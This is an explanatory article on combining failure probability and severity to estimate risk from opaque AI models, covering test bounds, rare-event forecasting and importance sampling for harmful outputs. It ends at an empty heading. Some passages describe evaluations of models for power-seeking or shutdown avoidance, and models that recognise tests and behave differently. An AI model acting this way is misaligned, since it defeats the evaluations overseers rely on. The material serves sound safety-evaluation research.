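# Combining failure probability and scale of consequences in estimating risk from opaque systems

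## The argument from opacity and the parts of a risk estimate

Risk estimation means working out how likely a system is to cause harm and how bad that harm would be, usually before anything has gone wrong. Engineers normally start from what they know about the system's parts, such as how often a valve sticks and what happens downstream when it does. They lack this knowledge for an opaque system, whose makers can observe what it does but cannot explain the mechanism that produces its behavior. The large AI models of the 2020s are the leading example. To estimate the risk from such a model, one must still judge how often it fails and how much harm its failures do, but with much less help from theory.

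One argument runs from opacity directly to catastrophe. Grace, Young and Hart (2024), in *Argument for AI x-risk from powerful black boxes*, set it out for AI Impacts, a research group that collects and examines arguments about the future of AI ("x-risk" is short for existential risk, a danger to humanity as a whole). It has four premises:

1. People have mostly built technology by understanding the mechanisms it relies on.
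2. Developers make current AI systems another way. They begin with a random system and alter it again and again towards the behaviour they want, so they do not understand the mechanisms that the finished system uses.
3. A system whose mechanisms nobody understands is likelier to have unwanted consequences than a well-understood one.
4. If a system of this kind is powerful, its unwanted consequences could reach the scale of a catastrophe.

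Grace and colleagues give two counterarguments. One disputes the first premise, because drug developers, for instance, seem to make a lot of progress by trial and error with little understanding of how drugs work. The blog version of the argument, *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (Grace and Young, 2024), makes the same point about biological products, which people used and improved for a long time without knowing how they worked. But Grace and Young illustrate the point with a phase 1 clinical trial and remark that medicine proceeds cautiously because this understanding is missing, which makes the precedent less reassuring.

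The other counterargument, which matters more here, is that even if opacity makes a technology unusually risky, nothing follows about the scale of the effect. If so, the risk to humanity as a whole could still be negligible. As Grace and Young put it, AI may be more likely to be dangerous without the harms being large enough to threaten humanity.

This objection points to a real weakness in the argument. The third premise compares probabilities of failure without giving a baseline or the size of the difference. A failure probability can rise a thousandfold, from one in a billion to one in a million, and still be very small. The fourth premise mentions scale, but attributes it to power rather than opacity. A large dam is also powerful, and engineers understand dams well. To judge whether the premises add up to a large risk, we need separate estimates of the probability of failure and the scale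 of its consequences, because the third premise concerns probability and the fourth concerns scale.

### In what sense a neural network is opaque

The phrase "black box" is slightly misleading because it suggests hidden contents. A neural network consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed series of simple arithmetic steps that turn an input into an output. Anyone who has the file can print every weight and, with enough patience, follow the whole calculation from input to output. They still could not say what most of the weights are for, or why the calculation produced one answer rather than another.

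Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, trace the difficulty to the way developers make these models. An optimisation procedure fits a vast number of free variables to data, rather than people designing and assembling each component, so the developers have no blueprint of the system's internal logic. Touzet and colleagues quote a contrast from an international report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The developers of a web search engine can explain what individual files and lines of code do and investigate why the engine found a particular result, but developers of a general-purpose AI model have only a minimal ability to do either. The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, as Computer Weekly quotes it, still describes the behaviour of such models as often hard to predict, "even for developers".

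Opacity in this sense differs from secrecy, because it would remain even if outside researchers could download a company's weights. It also comes in degrees. A minimal ability to explain a system is more than none, and interpretability research (the attempt to work out what goes on inside trained models) may increase that ability, although Touzet and colleagues judge its results limited so far. Opacity does not by itself make a system unreliable. A person can know from long observation that a machine jams once in a thousand runs without knowing why. The third premise therefore needs a reason to think that a lack of understanding leads to more failures.

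### Scenario, likelihood and consequence

The most widely used definition of risk in engineering comes from Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*. To ask about a risk, on their account, is to ask what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be if it did. Each possible scenario s then has a likelihood p and a consequence x, and the risk is the full set of these triplets:

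R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …}

In *The Words of Risk Analysis*, Kaplan (1997) gives the example of a fire or explosion with a likelihood of 0.01% and consequences of $100,000 in damage, two injuries, some environmental problems and a loss of reputation. The consequences of a scenario need not be a single number, and the risk is the full list of important scenarios, each with its likelihood and consequences.

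Kaplan and Garrick also separate risk from hazard. A hazard is a source of danger. The ocean is a hazard, and the risk of crossing it is much greater in a rowboat than on a liner. In their notation, a hazard is the same list without the likelihoods. This distinction is a useful test of the black-box argument, because "the consequences may be catastrophic" describes a hazard and becomes a statement of risk only when someone adds a likelihood.

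Kaplan and Garrick count awareness among the safeguards that stand between a hazard and a loss, so a driver who knows about a hole around the corner runs less risk than one who does not. They also treat risk as relative to the observer. Their example is a man in Los Angeles who would have seen no risk in reaching into his mailbox, because he did not know that somebody had put a rattlesnake in it. The makers of an opaque system are partly in his position, and their probability estimates may leave out hazards they have not noticed.

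Later practice makes this dependence on knowledge explicit. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) applies the three questions to reactors, and its *Level 3 PRA Project* page adds a fourth, about how confident the analysts are in their answers. *Risk-Informed Path Planning* (2026), a study of collision avoidance for autonomous ships, includes the background knowledge behind the probabilities in the description of the risk. Kaplan and Garrick themselves added a category, "other", for scenarios that nobody has thought of, and gave it a probability like any other category. This category probably deserves more attention than usual when the system is opaque, because the analyst cannot derive a list of failure modes from the design.

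ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (Guide 51, 2014), an international guide for people who write product safety standards, gives a shorter definition, in which risk combines how probable a harm is with how severe it would be. Touzet and colleagues adopt both definitions for AI. The ISO/IEC definition uses the probability of harm, whereas a test of an AI model usually measures the probability of a failure.

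### Failure, harm and severity

A failure occurs when a system does something it was not meant to do. Harm is injury or damage to people, property or the environment. Severity is the size of the harm, measured in a stated unit such as deaths or dollars. People don't distinguish these in ordinary talk, and the phrase "undesired consequences" in the third premise could mean a failure or a harm.

Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, a proposed method for deciding whether to deploy an AI system, distinguishes failure from harm. One of his examples is an AI agent that issues refunds. The agent fails if it tries to pay out more than its limit allows. But if a check on the company's server rejects every over-limit refund, whatever the model has written, the failure does no harm because no money leaves the account. The same would be true of a thousand such failures, even though they would look alarming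 in a test report.

Harm can also occur without a failure. A system may do what its makers intended and still injure someone, because the intention was bad or nobody considered the people affected. A person may also use a working system for their own purposes. ISO/IEC covers some of these cases as "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which means use the supplier did not intend but could have predicted from ordinary human behaviour. Srivastava treats both routes separately from failure and gives each its own calculation. For misuse, the analyst multiplies the probability that somebody tries, the probability that the attempt succeeds against the controls, and the average severity of a success. The probability of an attempt is hard to estimate because attackers respond to the system and its controls.

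An estimate based only on failures therefore leaves out some harm. This omission is mostly acceptable for the black-box argument, because it concerns systems that do unintended things, but it would make for a poor estimate of everything that can go wrong with AI.

### The working formula

The triplet does not yet tell anyone how to calculate. *Towards a Theory of Quantitative Vulnerability Analysis for Engineering Systems* (2026) criticises it on this ground, as too vague for analysis until the analyst gives likelihood and consequence a definite measure. One simple choice is to use probabilities for the likelihoods, a single unit of harm for the consequences, and the average as the summary. For failures this gives:

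expected aggregate harm = N × f × h × S

Here N is the number of uses in a stated period. The failure rate f is the probability that a single use fails. The spread to harm h is the probability that a failure causes harm. S is the average severity when harm occurs.

The last three factors come from *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026), which derives the expected loss from one decision as P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H]. The vertical bar means "given", and A is the level of automation, or how far the system acts without human checks. Expected loss equals the probability of harm times the average loss when harm occurs, provided that a decision without harm causes no loss. The probability of harm equals the probability of failure times the probability of harm given failure, provided that harm never occurs without a failure. This second condition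 excludes misuse and harmful intended behaviour. Srivastava and Sah also assume that the failure rate does not depend on the level of automation, but Srivastava's later version drops this assumption.

They work through a stylised case with invented figures. A lender's AI system handles 1,000 credit applications a month and fails on 3% of them, or 30. With hardly any human checking, 85% of the failures go through and do harm, an average of 25.5 a month. Each harm costs $50,000 in fines, legal costs and lost reputation, so the expected loss is 1,000 × 0.03 × 0.85 × $50,000 = $1,275,000 a month. If human reviewers instead catch 85% of the failures, h, the share that goes through, falls to 0.15. The expected loss then drops to $225,000 a month, even though the model fails just as often.

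Each factor is conditional on the one before it, which makes mistakes easy. In the first version of the example, 2.55% of all applications end in harm. An analyst who used that figure as h and multiplied it by the failure rate would count the failure rate twice and get an estimate 33 times too low. Severity is conditional too. Srivastava and Sah keep it at $50,000 when reviewers are added, but reviewers might catch mainly the less costly errors. If the harms they missed cost $100,000 on average, the monthly figure would be $450,000, twice what the simple calculation gives. Srivastava and Sah list the effect of automation on severity as an open question, and Srivastava's later version makes severity depend on how the whole system is set up.

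The result is also an average, not an actual loss. Srivastava and Sah overlook this in discussing Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after a faulty software deployment. They use the actual loss as the expected loss, divide it by an assumed maximum exposure of $500 million and an assumed h of 0.9, and conclude that the deployment had a 98% chance of failing. That conclusion doesn't follow, because a firm whose deployments fail once in ten thousand times would have had the same $440 million loss when one did.

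Averaging also hides the difference between a rare disaster and a frequent nuisance. Kaplan and Garrick object to "probability times consequence" because it treats the two as equal whenever their products match, and some rules give the disaster more weight. The product is still the natural starting point because it shows what each part contributes. The third premise of the black-box argument is about f, and the fourth is mainly about S. Neither premise involves h, and they involve N only if "powerful" includes "widely used".

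### A probability needs a unit

Suppose a developer reports that a model's failure probability is one in a million. Without a unit the statement is nearly empty. If it means one in a million per request, a person who makes ten requests a day for a year makes 3,650 of them and has about a 0.36% chance of seeing at least one failure. A million such people make 3.65 billion requests, with 3,650 failures to be expected among them and at least one practically certain. The same system is thus "one in a million", "one in 270" or "certain to fail", depending on whether the unit is one request, one user's year or everybody's year. (The two chances of at least one failure assume that requests fail independently of one another. The expected count of 3,650 does not need that assumption.)

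What counts as a single use matters just as much. If an AI agent takes 200 steps to finish a task, each step independently has a 0.1% chance of failing, and any failed step spoils the task, then about 18% of tasks fail. The same tests could be reported as a failure rate of 0.1% per step or 18% per task.

Common definitions of risk don't always specify the period or unit of exposure. *Developing a Quantitative Resiliency Approach* (2026) observes that the usual product of probability and consequence covers events at some point in a system's life without addressing time. Paté-Cornell, in a 2025 text for the Hoover Institution, does include a period. Where risk means simply the probability of failure, she defines it as the probability "in a given time frame". Srivastava's stricter rule, that every rate must name its unit of exposure and its denominator, is the one to follow. The factors must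 also use the same unit. If f is per request, N must count requests, because multiplying a yearly failure probability by a number of requests gives a meaningless result.

Some probabilities are not based on repeated trials. Kaplan distinguishes a frequency, which someone could count in a repeated situation, from a degree of confidence about a single event, such as a mission to Mars. He adds a mixed case, in which a frequency exists but nobody has measured it, so the analyst can only assign a probability to each possible value. The failure rate of a newly trained model is a mixed case, while the probability that AI causes a catastrophe this century is closer to a degree of confidence about a single event.

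The third premise, that opaque systems are more likely to have unwanted consequences, also doesn't specify a unit. It could refer to the failure rate per use or to the expected number of failures per year across all users, N × f. By the second measure, an opaque system with twice the failure rate and a tenth of the uses would fail only a fifth as often as the system its makers understand.

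## Estimating how often an opaque system fails from tests

The developer of an opaque system cannot work out its failure rate from its design, so they have to run it and count the failures. Suppose they test the system on n tasks, randomly sampled from those people will later give it, and it passes them all. Even this result, the best possible, doesn't show that the failure rate is zero, because a system that fails once in ten thousand uses will usually pass a hundred tests. The developer has to work out how high the failure rate could be without showing up in the n tasks.

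### What a clean test rules out

If each test fails with probability f, independently of the others, a single test passes with probability 1 − f and all n pass with probability (1 − f)^n. A high failure rate makes a clean result very unlikely. At a rate of 1%, for example, a series of 1,000 tests would come out clean only about four times in 100,000. To get an upper bound on f, the analyst finds the rate at which a clean result would have had just a 5% chance:

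(1 − f)^n = 0.05, so f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Any higher rate would have produced at least one failure in more than 95% of such tests, and in that sense the developer can reject it "at 95% confidence". To claim a 95% probability that the true rate lies below the bound, the developer would also need a prior, meaning a judgement about which rates were plausible before the test.

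Srivastava gives the resulting numbers of tests: 29 trials without a failure to bound the rate below 10%, 299 to bound it below 1%, and 2,995 to bound it below 0.1%. Each tenfold improvement requires about ten times as many tests, and 0.1% is still a high rate for a system in wide use. A model that passes all 2,995 tests could still fail nearly 1,000 times in a million uses. The bound is only an upper limit on the failure rate, so a model with the same score might also never fail.

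The number of tests needed becomes impractical at the scale of a popular chatbot. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of more than 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT. To show at 95% confidence that such a system fails less than once a day on average, a developer would need about 7.5 billion tests with no failures, equal to three days of messages.

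Srivastava adds that the developer should set the highest tolerable failure rate before the test. If the upper bound calculated from the results exceeds that rate, the claim stays unresolved, however good the raw score looks. He gives the example of an AI agent that completes 60 task runs without exceeding its authority. The upper bound on its failure rate is still 6%, using a slightly stricter two-sided interval, and a rate that high would be worrying in an agent that can move money.

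### The chance of at least one failure

Where one failure would be too many, the developer needs a different quantity, the chance that n uses include any failure at all. The chance that none of them fails is (1 − f)^n, so:

P(at least one failure) = 1 − (1 − f)^n ≈ 1 − e^(−nf)

Butler and Finelli derived this in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) for flight-control and similar programs, which run the same code many times a second. They assume that the probability of failure per input stays constant, and note that a changing probability would be even harder to measure.

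Suppose a system fails with probability f = 10⁻⁶ per use and is used n = 10⁶ times. The expected number of failures, nf, is 1, but the chance of at least one is 1 − e⁻¹, or 63%. There is a 37% chance of no failures, a 37% chance of exactly one and a 26% chance of two or more, which average to one. The expected number and the chance of at least one are easy to confuse, and *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) does so in a footnote, where it approximates 1 − (1 − f)^n as nf for exactly this case and gets 1. The approximation is good only while nf is small. At nf = 0.01 the chance of at least one failure is 0.995%, almost the same as nf, but at nf = 3 it is 95%.

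If a system passes n tests without failing, its failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n. At that rate, it has a 95% chance of failing at least once in its next n uses. A million tests without a failure therefore cannot rule out a 95% chance of at least one failure in the next million uses.

### Why very low failure rates resist testing

Engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. Civil aircraft were usually required to have fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out that this requirement is less extreme than it looks, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of one such failure. They then ask whether anyone could show that software meets the requirement.

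Their central result concerns an observer who has watched a program run for t₀ hours without a failure. They assume that failures arrive at a constant but unknown rate λ per hour. If the observer knew λ, the chance of getting through another t hours would be e^(−λt). Since the observer does not know it, they average this over the values of λ that remain plausible. With a flexible family of priors described by two numbers, a and b, the answer is:

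P(no failure in the next t hours) = ((b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t))^a

For an observer with no prior knowledge, Littlewood and Strigini reduce this to t₀/(t₀ + t). This corresponds to a = 1 and b = 0, which treats every value of λ as equally plausible before testing. After t₀ hours without a failure, the plausibility of each λ is proportional to e^(−λt₀), and averaging e^(−λt) with those weights gives t₀/(t₀ + t).

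Setting t equal to t₀ gives a probability of one half. A system that has run for a thousand hours without failure therefore has an even chance of running for another thousand, and only about a 9% chance of running for ten thousand more. To be 99% sure of the next thousand hours, an observer must first see 99,000 hours without failure. Even odds of surviving another billion hours would require a billion hours of failure-free observation, or about 114,000 years.

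The result depends on a constant failure rate, on test conditions that match later use, and on the ignorance prior. Littlewood and Strigini defend the constant rate as plausible when only the time to the next failure matters. The prior is easier to dispute. They accept that one could represent ignorance in other ways, but argue that no such adjustment closes a gap of several orders of magnitude. The classical bound, which uses no prior, is about 3/t₀ per hour and leads to a similar conclusion. They also calculate that someone who wants even odds of a million hours without failure, but will test for only a thousand, must practically start out believing the system has those odds. The test then adds almost no support, and the conclusion depends on whatever justified the initial belief.

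Butler and Finelli reach the same obstacle by calculating how long it would take to see a single failure. A system with a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing in a ten-hour mission fails about once in 10¹⁰ hours. The expected wait is more than a million years when testing one copy and 114 years when testing 10,000 copies at once. Even then, one failure is a poor basis for an estimate.

Repairing each fault as it turns up improves the system, with diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini report that after 40 failures in tests of a command and control system, the total time on test was about 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure. After 130 failures, it was about 70 times. They explain that the faults that cause the most failures are found first, so each later fault takes longer to find and removing it helps less. In data on some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused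 an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the improvement in one experimental program and estimated that it would have to lose 23 bugs to meet an aviation-grade target, and that finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

A repair can also introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini see no way to gain confidence in a repair except to run the software for a long time afterwards. The problem is worse when a developer retrains a neural network after a failed test, because retraining may change behaviour well beyond the failure it was meant to correct. Strictly, the developer has to start counting clean tests from zero after each change.

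Engineers can have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the majority decide. If each version fails once in a million runs, and they fail independently, two or more fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But independence is hard to confirm by testing, because joint failures are very rare. Butler and Finelli describe versions that each fail at a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour and fail together at 10⁻⁵ per hour. A year of testing would probably show no joint failure, and an engineer who then assumed independence would put the system's failure rate about 300 times too low. A good track record also helps little. If all n products of a development method have met their targets, and nobody knew anything about the method beforehand, the expected chance that the next product succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes this is 11/12, which leaves about an 8% chance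 that the next product misses its target.

According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for software at its most demanding safety level, even though it states that these techniques can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

These results show how little anyone can rule out by watching an opaque system from outside, not that such a system fails often. They apply equally to well-understood software if tests are the only evidence. Language models have one advantage over flight computers, in that developers can run many tests quickly and in parallel. Butler and Finelli considered a system that receives one input a month and takes a tenth of a second to process it, and found that 16 days of testing could in theory be enough to reach their target. The benefit depends on the ratio of tests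 to uses, which is low for a popular language model because it is as quick and cheap to use as to test. Somebody also has to decide whether each output was a failure, which may take longer than producing it.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small test

Testing a language model can yield the probability of a harmful answer as well as a pass or a fail. A language model normally chooses its words partly at random, so it may refuse a query 999 times and give a harmful answer the thousandth time. A test that samples one answer per query would most likely record a pass. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at the AI developer Anthropic, uses the probability of a harmful answer to each tested query to forecast what will happen over many more queries.

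Jones and colleagues begin with the probability p that a given query produces the unwanted behaviour. The failure rate f is the average of p over all the queries people send. A small number of queries with a high p can account for most of this average, so they concentrate on the highest values of p. With 1,000 test queries, they can observe the level of p that one query in a hundred exceeds and, roughly, the level that one in a thousand exceeds. They have to extrapolate to estimate the level that one in 100,000 exceeds.

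To do this they convert each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima and other rare extremes, suggests that under fairly general conditions the highest scores follow a simple pattern:

log(share of queries scoring above ψ) = aψ + b

Jones and colleagues fit this straight line to the ten highest scores in the test, extend it to where the share is one divided by the number of queries they expect in use, and convert the score at that point back into a probability. Suppose, for illustration, that one query in 100 scores above −2.5 and one in 1,000 above −2.0, so the share falls tenfold for every half point. If the line is extended, one query in 10,000 scores above −1.5 and one in 100,000 above −1.0. These four scores correspond to p of about 0.000005, 0.0006, 0.01 and 0.07. A test of 1,000 queries with one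 answer each would very probably show no failures, yet a deployment of 100,000 queries would be likely to include one that fails about one time in fifteen.

The extended line gives forecasts of the p of the worst query, the share of queries with p above a chosen threshold, and the chance that at least one answer shows the behaviour. The last forecast uses 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), which is the earlier formula with a separate probability for each use.

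The main experiments used 100,000 automatically written queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The researchers used 100, 500 or 1,000 queries to forecast how bad the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 would be. For most of this work, p was the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which can be calculated without sampling thousands of answers. The researchers compared their forecasts with a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores and uses the tail of that curve to estimate the extremes, so ordinary queries largely determine its forecast for the worst ones. The errors below are in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a forecast ten times too high or too low.

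| Forecast by Jones and colleagues | Line through ten highest scores | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Worst query, average error | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Worst query, share of forecasts too low | 34% | 72% |
| Share of queries above a threshold, average error | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one occurrence, from 1,000 test queries, average error | 1.3 | 2.5 |

Among forecasts that used 900 queries to predict the risk at 90,000, 86% of those for misuse came within a factor of ten of the true risk, as did 72% of those across all the worst-query settings.

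The method clearly beats the baseline, but its average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50. Most forecasts are decent, but some are very wrong. If 72% are within one order of magnitude and the overall average is 1.7, the remaining 28% must miss by about 3.5 orders of magnitude or more on average, which is a factor of several thousand. This is partly because a line through ten points depends heavily on which ten queries were in the sample. The errors lean towards overestimates, which is better than the reverse because an underestimate gives a false sense of security.

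Jones and colleagues also ran smaller experiments that came closer to real use. In one, they sampled complete answers and checked them for key information, and their forecasts for the worst query were off by an average of only 0.17 orders of magnitude. In another, they gave a model thousands of different instructions about its role and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The forecasts were again better than the baseline, but Jones and colleagues caution that multiple-choice answers may not match what a model does when it can respond freely.

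These experiments used Claude 3 and 3.5 models from 2024, so the results are evidence about the method but only weak evidence of how often the models of late 2026 fail. The longest forecasts covered an increase of three orders of magnitude, whereas going from 1,000 tests to a billion uses takes six. Jones and colleagues expect the line to hold further out, but checking this would take billions of queries, which the method is meant to avoid.

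### Sampling rare outputs more efficiently

The forecasts need a value of p for each query, and measuring a small p takes many attempts. If a harmful answer comes up once in 10,000 attempts, a test of 1,000 attempts will produce none about nine times out of ten. Jones and colleagues avoided most of this sampling by considering only one fixed sentence, but harmful answers can take many forms.

Importance sampling, an established statistical method for rare events, offers another way. The analyst draws samples from a second distribution in which the event is common, and then corrects for having done so. Each sample gets a weight equal to its probability under the original distribution divided by its probability under the second one:

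estimate of p = (1/k) × Σ [P(xᵢ) / Q(xᵢ)] × h(xᵢ)

Here k is the number of samples, P is the original distribution, Q is the second one, and h is 1 if output xᵢ shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the behaviour has a probability of 1 in 10,000 under P and 1 in 2 under Q, and that Q raises the probability of every output that shows it by a factor of 5,000. A thousand samples from Q then contain about 500 outputs that show the behaviour, each with a weight of 1/5,000. The weights add up to about 0.1, and dividing by 1,000 gives about 0.0001, which is the correct probability under P. A thousand samples from P would usually contain no outputs that show the behaviour.

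The estimate is correct on average as long as Q can produce everything that P can. In practice, Q may very rarely produce some kinds of failure that P produces. Most runs then miss these failures and give estimates that are too low, while an occasional run includes one and gives it an enormous weight.

Angell and colleagues applied the method to language models, using a deliberately altered copy of each model to supply Q. They tested five small open-weight models on 313 harmful requests from a public benchmark, and sampled 10,000 answers per request as a reference. When each model gave only its most likely answer, between 0.3% and 16.6% of the requests got a harmful answer, depending on the model. Over 10,000 samples, between 17.9% and 99.5% of the requests got at least one. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B looked equally safe when judged on their most likely answers, at 1.6% each, but reached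 74.0% and 63.9% over 10,000 samples. Importance sampling matched the reference estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples.

The reference limits how much this comparison proves. An event with a probability of 1 in 10,000 occurs about once in 10,000 samples, and if it never occurs, the zero-failure bound excludes only rates above about 3 in 10,000. Angell and colleagues excluded requests that had no harmful answer in the reference from the comparison. Their method also gives far smaller values, including one of 5 × 10⁻¹², and the experiment could not confirm those.

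Angell and colleagues also had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without any attempt at deception. The rewording often changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, in one case from about one in eight million to 28%. An estimate for one wording is therefore of little use for predicting the risk from another. But using 30% of the 7,725 reworded requests together, they predicted fairly accurately how likely the rest were to include a request above a given level of risk. This was an easier task than the one Jones and colleagues attempted, because the unseen requests were only about twice as numerous as the tested ones and most were rewordings of requests already in the test.

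Papers from July to October 2026 extend this work in several ways. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) address the weak reference by choosing events whose probabilities they could establish independently. Their method also needs no examples of the rare event to construct Q. For one family of events with probabilities between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹, it was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, counting the computation needed to build Q. On GPT-2 Small, the smaller of their two models, 95% of the estimates for events rarer than 10⁻⁷ fell within a factor of about 16 of the true value, on average across events. But even the larger model, a version of Gemma-2, has only about 2.6 billion weights, and the events with the 800-fold gain concerned whether particular words or word fragments appeared in the text, which is much easier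 to define than harm.

Liu and colleagues estimate the probability of failure without a second model. They start many answers at once, give each an equal weight, and pause at intervals to group the unfinished answers by how likely they seem to end in failure. They then copy answers in the groups that seem most likely to fail and drop some in the crowded groups, adjusting the weights so that each group keeps its total. If one unfinished answer with a weight of 1/100 becomes ten copies, each copy has a weight of 1/1,000. The estimate is the total weight of the finished answers that are failures. They prove that this estimate is correct on average however the answers are grouped, so a bad guess about which answers are likely to fail only makes it less precise. An analyst who later changes the definition of a failure can reuse the same answers.

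Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, observe that some common error measures fail when an estimator returns exactly zero, as estimators often do for the rarest events. They propose a score that stays finite and lets the user choose how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates. They tested it on very small models, with events whose probabilities were between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹, and the ranking of methods depended on that choice. Their own method mostly scored best when both errors were penalized about equally, but an older method that tends to overestimate could score better when underestimates were penalized much more. Penalizing underestimates more seems right for catastrophic failures, so the less accurate estimator may be the better choice for them.

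### What breaks these estimates

All of these calculations assume that the tests resemble later use. Littlewood and Strigini insist that a product's reliability depends on its environment, and note that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another. Suppose that 1% of real uses are of a kind missing from the tests, and that the model fails on a tenth of those. These failures add 0.001 to the overall failure rate, and no number of tests on the other 99% will reveal them. Engineers can often deal with such gaps by testing a structure under a heavier load than it will carry in use, because a beam that holds ten tonnes will also hold nine. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software lacks this continuity, so passing one test doesn't guarantee success in a similar case. The effect of rewording suggests that the same is true of language models. Jones and colleagues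 don't study differences between tests and use, but they suggest building the tests from past queries or a small trial release, which helps until people start using the model for something new.

People also adapt to the model. Jones and colleagues simulated users whose queries did not depend on the model's earlier answers, but a determined person who gets a refusal will try something else. If one query in 100,000 has a 50% chance of producing a harmful answer and the rest have none, the failure rate is 5 in a million for the public but 50% for anyone who has found that query. If they tell others about it, the rate for the public also rises, even though the model has not changed.

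Dependence between trials is a less obvious problem. Suppose a developer runs 3,000 tests and sees no failures, but the tests are 100 slight variations on each of 30 basic tasks. If the variations on a task always pass or fail together, the developer really has 30 trials, and the upper bound is nearly 10% instead of 0.1%. The correct bound will usually be somewhere in between, but the developer can't tell where from the test score. Dependence matters in use too. If failures come in bursts of 1,000, a system with f = 10⁻⁶ still averages one failure per million uses, but has only about a 0.1% chance of any failure in that million. Failures then come as a rare, large event, which becomes important when many systems share a fault.

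Errors in judging the outputs also matter more as failures become rarer. Angell and colleagues used another language model to decide which answers were harmful, and they list this as a limitation. If a judge detects only half of the failures, a test that finds none supports an upper bound on the failure rate twice as high as the formula gives. False alarms can be worse, because a judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 will produce about 100 false alarms for every real failure when the real rate is one in a million. Somebody therefore has to check the flagged answers by hand.

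Finally, a model might recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. A million tests without a failure would then bound the failure rate only in situations that look like tests to the model. Running more of the same tests would not help, nor would importance sampling, which measures the probability of an output given the test query. Testing on recorded real queries makes tests harder to distinguish from ordinary use. Developers can also keep counting failures after release, and Jones and colleagues propose tracking the highest per-query failure probability during use as an early warning. Data from real use avoids the problem of unrealistic tests, but any failures affect real people.

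## How lack of understanding changes the probability

Someone who calls an opaque system riskier may mean that it fails more often, or only that nobody can tell how often it fails. The third premise of the black-box argument, as Grace and colleagues state it, is that such a system fails more often. This is a claim about the system's actual failure rate, not about what people know of it. If the makers of a machine that fails once in a billion runs lost all their drawings and notes, the machine would still fail at the same rate, but they would find it much harder to convince anyone of that rate. However, ignorance can raise the estimated failure rate, and a developer deciding whether to release a system has only the estimate to go on.

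### What knowledge of the mechanism adds to test results

Understanding how a system works can rule out a failure that nobody has tested for. If a heating element cannot get hot enough to ignite its casing, an engineer can rule out that cause of fire without running the element for a million hours.

Understanding a system also lets an engineer divide it into parts and test each one. Suppose a tank overflows only if a valve, a backup valve and an alarm all fail on the same occasion, and each fails once in a thousand occasions. If they fail independently, the tank overflows once in a billion occasions. By the zero-failure bound, about 3,000 tests of each part without a failure would support the one-in-a-thousand figure. Supporting the one-in-a-billion figure by testing only the whole system would take about three billion tests without a failure.

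Fault tree analysis works backwards from an accident to the combinations of smaller failures that could produce it. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, point to a 1975 study of nuclear reactors as its first large-scale use. They observe that classical methods like this one assume analysts can broadly identify in advance the ways a system fails. That assumption suits machines with well-understood components but suits language models badly, partly because their decision logic is opaque and partly because they can fail in ways that hide the error.

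The calculation for the tank also assumes that the valves and the alarm fail independently, which again requires knowledge of the design. If they all need the same power supply, and it fails once in 100,000 occasions, the tank overflows at least that often, which is about 10,000 times the calculated rate. Anyone with the wiring diagram can see the shared supply, but an observer who only watches the tank has to wait for an overflow.

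Understanding matters most when conditions change. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) describes an example from the control systems of the 1970s and 1980s. Simple controllers such as thermostats had long worked without unexpected behaviour. Adaptive controllers, which adjust their own settings to the machine they run, could work well for a long time, suddenly begin to oscillate, and then settle down again. While the machine ran smoothly, its signals varied too little for the controller to find the right settings, so the settings drifted. The oscillation made the signals vary again, and the controller corrected itself. The designers could not predict this because it happened only on the real machine. An observer who only counted failures would have grown more confident with each smooth hour, even though the smooth running was causing the settings to drift.

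Williams and Yampolskiy give a similar example from neural networks. An image classifier can do well on its training data, its test data and other datasets, and still give a wrong answer after someone changes a single pixel. One explanation they report is that classifiers rely on features that help identify images but that people cannot see. Testers who don't know about these features have little reason to try the images that would expose them.

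### How uncertainty alone raises the expected rate

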